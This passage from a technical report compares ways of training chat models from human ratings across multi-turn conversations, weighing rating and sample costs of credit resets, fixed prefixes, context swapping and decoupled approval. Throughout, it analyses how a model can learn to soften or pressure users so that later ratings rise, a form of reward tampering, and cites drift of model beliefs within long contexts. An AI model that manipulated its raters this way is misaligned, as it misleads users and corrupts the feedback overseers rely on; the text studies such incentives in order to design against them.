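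A model's expressed opinions can also change within a single conversation, without any training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models questions about morality, safety and politics, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers. Reading had a smaller effect, but Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts on related topics. When the models looked for material themselves, the share of changed answers ranged from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

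Models probably change their minds less easily than these debates suggest, because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which different models disagreed. But the debates changed the models' actions as well as their stated opinions. When GPT-5 had to pick a tool or an action that implied an opinion, its choice changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In conversations where one side tried to persuade the other, stated opinions moved early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

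These results are about models and don't show that human raters drift in the same way. But a chatbot whose opinions shift during a long conversation may give its user different advice at the end than at the beginning, even though no training step rewarded the change. Many developers also use language models as raters, and a model that rates many replies in one long context could change its standards along the way. Developers can easily prevent this by starting each rating with a fresh context, which restores the model's original answers. The rater still has to read the conversation it is judging, though, so the contents of that conversation can still influence its rating.

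Human raters can't start afresh, and some of Meta's figures are consistent with a drift in their standards. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in stored conversations 72.5% of the time for September's data, but only 55.8% for November's. The annotation guidelines changed little over the period. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between batches of data. The chat model and the conversations also changed, so the figures can't show whether the annotators' standards did.

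None of the rater remedies removes this kind of influence at its source, since it doesn't come from the ratings. Rotating raters could limit how much of one model's output each person reads, which should slow any drift, but this seems to be untested. Delayed ratings can at least reveal the effect, as users' later regrets did in the Claude data. Better-informed raters could mark down replies that influence people in unwanted ways, and training would then tend to reduce them. However, Baldo and colleagues note that their penalties can only target behaviour that already shows in the model's replies.

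## How many ratings and samples does each design need, and can they be combined?

The four designs also differ in how many ratings and samples they need. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of four turns each, and people rate every reply, without a reward model to extend their judgements.

| Design | Ratings | Replies the model writes | Replies raters read | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per conversation | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
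| Credit reset after every turn | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Fixed human-written prefixes, one pass | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 1 |
| Context swapping | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4 or more |
| Decoupled approval | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |

The row for fixed prefixes doesn't count the 4,000 user messages and 3,000 assistant replies that people have to write once. If one person rates the model's replies to all four prefixes of a conversation in order, raters read those 3,000 written replies as well as the model's own. If four different people rate them, they read 10,000 replies in total, because each person has to read all the replies that come before the one they rate.

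### More signals from the same conversations

Suppose a developer wants to tell apart two replies whose worth differs by $g$, and single ratings vary around their average with variance $v$. With $n$ ratings of each reply, the difference between the two averages has variance $2v/n$. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{8v}{g^2}$$

Suppose two openings differ by 0.1 and lead to equally good later replies, and a user's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1, so $v = 0.01$. If training credits each opening with its own rating, eight ratings of each are enough to tell them apart. If it credits them with the sum of four ratings, the variances add up to 0.04 and the developer needs 32 conversations with each opening. A single score for the whole conversation might be steadier than a sum of four, but it still wouldn't show which reply was responsible for the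 score.

Scoring each turn instead of each conversation requires more scores but no more replies from the model. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *TL-GRPO* (2026) makes this comparison at each turn, for tasks in which a model improves an answer step by step. With eight attempts of four turns each, both methods sample 32 replies per task, but scoring conversations yields eight scores and scoring turns yields 32. A program can check the answers in those tasks, so the extra scores take little effort, but human raters would have to give four times as many ratings.

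Crediting each turn with its later effects does require more samples. In REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, the model finishes a conversation, then goes back to one turn and finishes it again. For four-turn conversations, the second ending takes 2.5 replies on average, so 1,000 conversations require 6,500 replies and 2,000 scores, and each yields one comparison. A comparison at every turn would take 14 replies per conversation, against eight with a credit reset. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) reports similar proportions for 500 simulated dialogues. Methods that branch at individual turns sampled 2,500 conversations, compared with 1,000 for methods that score whole conversations. The branching methods also made the recommender worse, probably because of noise.

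### What the cheaper signal misses

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, compared myopic training with training on later rewards, using the same amount of data for each. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, negotiated with a fixed copy of itself in six kinds of task, for 400 conversations a round over four rounds. The reward came only at the end of a conversation and was higher for better deals and faster agreement. The myopic version trained on each turn with a discount factor of zero. The other version, IterPO, used the finished conversations to train a second model to predict the eventual reward of a reply. That prediction served as the reply's reward in training, so IterPO could score a new reply without continuing the conversation.

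| Task | Before training | Discount factor zero | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Five-issue alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Averaged over the six tasks, myopic training achieved about 60% of IterPO's gain. It matched IterPO where price was the only issue and fell furthest behind on dividing items and on the five-issue alliance, where a useful early question or concession brings its reward several turns later.

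The comparison favours IterPO too much for a chatbot. IterPO's predictions come from observed outcomes, like those of the satisfaction model that put softening back at 1.4 in the cover-letter example. In a negotiation, the task is to change the other side's position, so the scores can't distinguish a good argument from undue pressure.

### Making each rating go further

Developers usually fit a reward model to a limited number of ratings and let it score the rest. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how few ratings this can take. They trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between two replies to the same prompt. In the standard version, the model wrote all the replies before training began. In the efficient version, training updated both the model and the reward model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the model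 wrote 16 replies, and the program selected for rating the pair whose outcome an ensemble of 100 reward predictors disagreed on most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the efficient version matched the standard version's performance with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices by extending two fitted curves. They measured the tenfold saving with a simulated rater built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same simulated rater judged the final results, so the experiment can't distinguish real improvement from learning what that rater likes. They leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

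Saving ratings this way takes more computation. The model writes 16 replies to each rated prompt and 16 more to an unrated one, so 4,000 ratings would require 128,000 sampled replies. The extra computation is probably still worthwhile when people do the rating.

### Reusing prefixes

Fixed prefixes fit this approach well, since Asghari and colleagues fixed their prompts in advance and collected fresh replies to them. A developer can reuse a prefix for any number of passes, but the ratings become outdated because each one describes a reply that the current model may no longer write. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated improvement steps can quickly lead a model to write replies unlike any in the data, so they collect new conversations after every round. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because if the model's replies vary little, the predictor learns from only a few kinds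 of reply and its scores for others may be unreliable.

The prefixes become outdated when the model's own earlier replies no longer resemble the written ones, which is the covariate shift described earlier. REFUEL's results give a hint of how quickly this happens. Its average win rate was 56.3% after one round of self-generated conversations and 56.6% after a second round with renewed histories, a difference well within the noise, though two rounds are too few to show what happens over a long run. A developer could check directly by comparing ratings of, for example, fifth replies on the fixed prefixes and in the model's own conversations, and write new prefixes when the gap grows.

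The written replies can also serve as demonstrations, which need no ratings. In Uesato and colleagues' simulated world, an agent that only imitated a competent demonstrator scored 14.0, against 13.7 for decoupled approval. But the agent couldn't tamper with those demonstrations, and it did much worse when demonstrations reached it through the movable blocks.

### Why swapping needs so many learners

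Context swapping divides the ratings among several learners. With four learners and a new user for every conversation, no learner writes twice in the same conversation, but if there are 4,000 ratings, each learner gets only 1,000. Giving each learner 4,000, as a single learner would have had, takes 16,000 ratings.

If users return, or the product remembers them, a learner can benefit later from a user it has made more lenient. To prevent this, the number of learners must exceed the number of turns between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to the same user before the next ranking. If selection follows every 100 turns, the design needs at least 101 learners. A total of 4,000 ratings would give each learner about 40, and giving each learner 4,000 would take 404,000. In the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, each learner consisted of one number, so a population of 1,000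 took little compute, but a hundred language models would take a lot.

### The noise that decoupling adds

Decoupled approval needs a second reply at every turn, which is cheap to sample, but it also makes the ratings noisier. In the cover-letter example, let the model press in 20% of its replies, so $p = 0.2$, and ignore the ceiling of 1 on the rating scale. Pressure adds 0.5 to the rating of whichever reply the user is asked about. The shift is therefore 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, with variance

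$$0.5^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04$$

Plain and softening differ by 0.1, so the formula for $n$ gives 32 ratings of each from this noise alone. The user's own variation of 0.01 raises that to 40. In general, the shift requires $200\,p(1-p)$ ratings of each reply. That is 50 when the model presses half the time and about 4 when it presses 2% of the time, so this noise shrinks as training makes pressing rarer.

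Most of these extra ratings are avoidable. If the user rates a plain and a softening reply after the same sent reply, subtracting one rating from the other cancels the shift, just as a comparison does. Only the user's own variation remains, so eight pairs are enough instead of 40 ratings of each kind of reply. The model then writes three replies per turn, or 12,000 in the common case, and the user gives 8,000 ratings or makes 4,000 comparisons. REFUEL benefits from the same subtraction, because it uses the score of one reply as the baseline for the other.

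A learned baseline could achieve something similar with a single rating. Under decoupling, the baseline can depend on the sent reply without biasing the update, because the model draws the rated reply independently. The baseline could therefore learn how much ratings rise after pressing replies and subtract the expected rise. In ordinary training, the sent reply is also the rated one, so the same baseline would subtract the signal along with the noise.

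The cancellation proved by Uesato and colleagues also assumes that the model draws the rated replies at random from its policy. Asghari and colleagues select replies instead, so the gradient term no longer averages to zero, and a constant shift in raw ratings could change the update. A constant did matter in their training, which eventually collapsed unless they added a small positive number to every training signal. A developer who wants to combine the two methods should therefore collect comparisons, which remove the shift before it reaches the update.

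The published experiments give little idea of how many ratings a design needs in total. Uesato and colleagues ran about 100 million steps, with one approval score at each. At ten seconds a score, that would take a person about 139 years of full-time work. Many of their runs levelled off much earlier, but they say they studied behaviour only in the limit and warn that their comparisons between algorithms may not hold with realistic amounts of data.

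They also argue, more optimistically, that approval is a stronger signal than a reward that arrives many steps later. They cite earlier systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, helped by unsupervised practice. Approval scores can also show how much a choice matters. If a supervisor gives nearly the same score to every option in an unimportant situation, training concentrates on important situations. Using comparisons to remove the noise also removes that information.

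### Which pairs are worth combining

In the table, "same turn" means pressure that works through the reply the model sends. No pair stops a reply from persuading its rater, who has to read it.

| Pair | Later turns | Same turn | What the second design adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reset, decoupled approval | Covered without selection | Covered without selection | Protection within the turn |
| Fixed prefixes, decoupled approval | Covered | Covered | Protection within the turn |
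| Credit reset, context swapping | Covered, if swapping works | Open | Protection under selection |
| Fixed prefixes, credit reset | Covered | Open | Nothing |
| Fixed prefixes, context swapping | Covered | Open | Nothing |

Uesato and colleagues published the first of these pairs as one algorithm, and the two parts should be used together. Later ratings can't result from a reply that nobody sent, so crediting the rated reply with them would only add noise. If a developer credited the sent reply with later ratings instead, training would again reward softening.

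Combining fixed prefixes with decoupling covers both routes and can need fewer samples than decoupling alone. The conversation stops after the rated reply, so no reply needs to be sent. A rater can judge the reply as a proposal, before the model's actions have affected her or the rating system. If pressure works only through sent replies, she gives plain replies 0.6, softening replies 0.5 and pressing replies 0.3, without the added variance of 0.04. The model writes 4,000 replies instead of 8,000. The combination has the drawbacks of fixed prefixes, and it is hard to judge a reply whose effects nobody sees.

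Swapping works only with a credit reset. If every learner received the total score of the conversations it took part in, a learner that softened the user would again share in the later gain. With a credit reset, swapping helps only if something else brings the incentive back, such as selection among learners or the pooling of old and new ratings that misled Q-learning. Otherwise, it divides the data for no benefit. Swapping also has no benefit with fixed prefixes, because all learners answer the same contexts.

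Decoupled approval also leaves a bias when a developer selects between learners, which swapping could remove. For example, two learners might train with decoupled approval in separate conversations, where one always sends the plain reply and the other always presses. The first gets an average rating of 0.6 and the second gets 0.8, because the second learner's sent replies raise the ratings of its queried ones. Decoupling corrects the comparison between replies of the same learner, but a developer who keeps the learner with the higher average will keep the one that presses.

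The developer could instead let one learner's reply enter the conversation and have the user rate another's. If a share $q$ of all sent replies press, and the program assigns learners at random, the averages become

$$\text{plain: } 0.6 + 0.5q, \qquad \text{pressing: } 0.3 + 0.5q$$

and the plain learner wins by 0.3 whatever the value of $q$. Ranking the learners on a shared set of fixed prefixes, with raters judging their replies as proposals, gives the same order without running the learners in parallel conversations.
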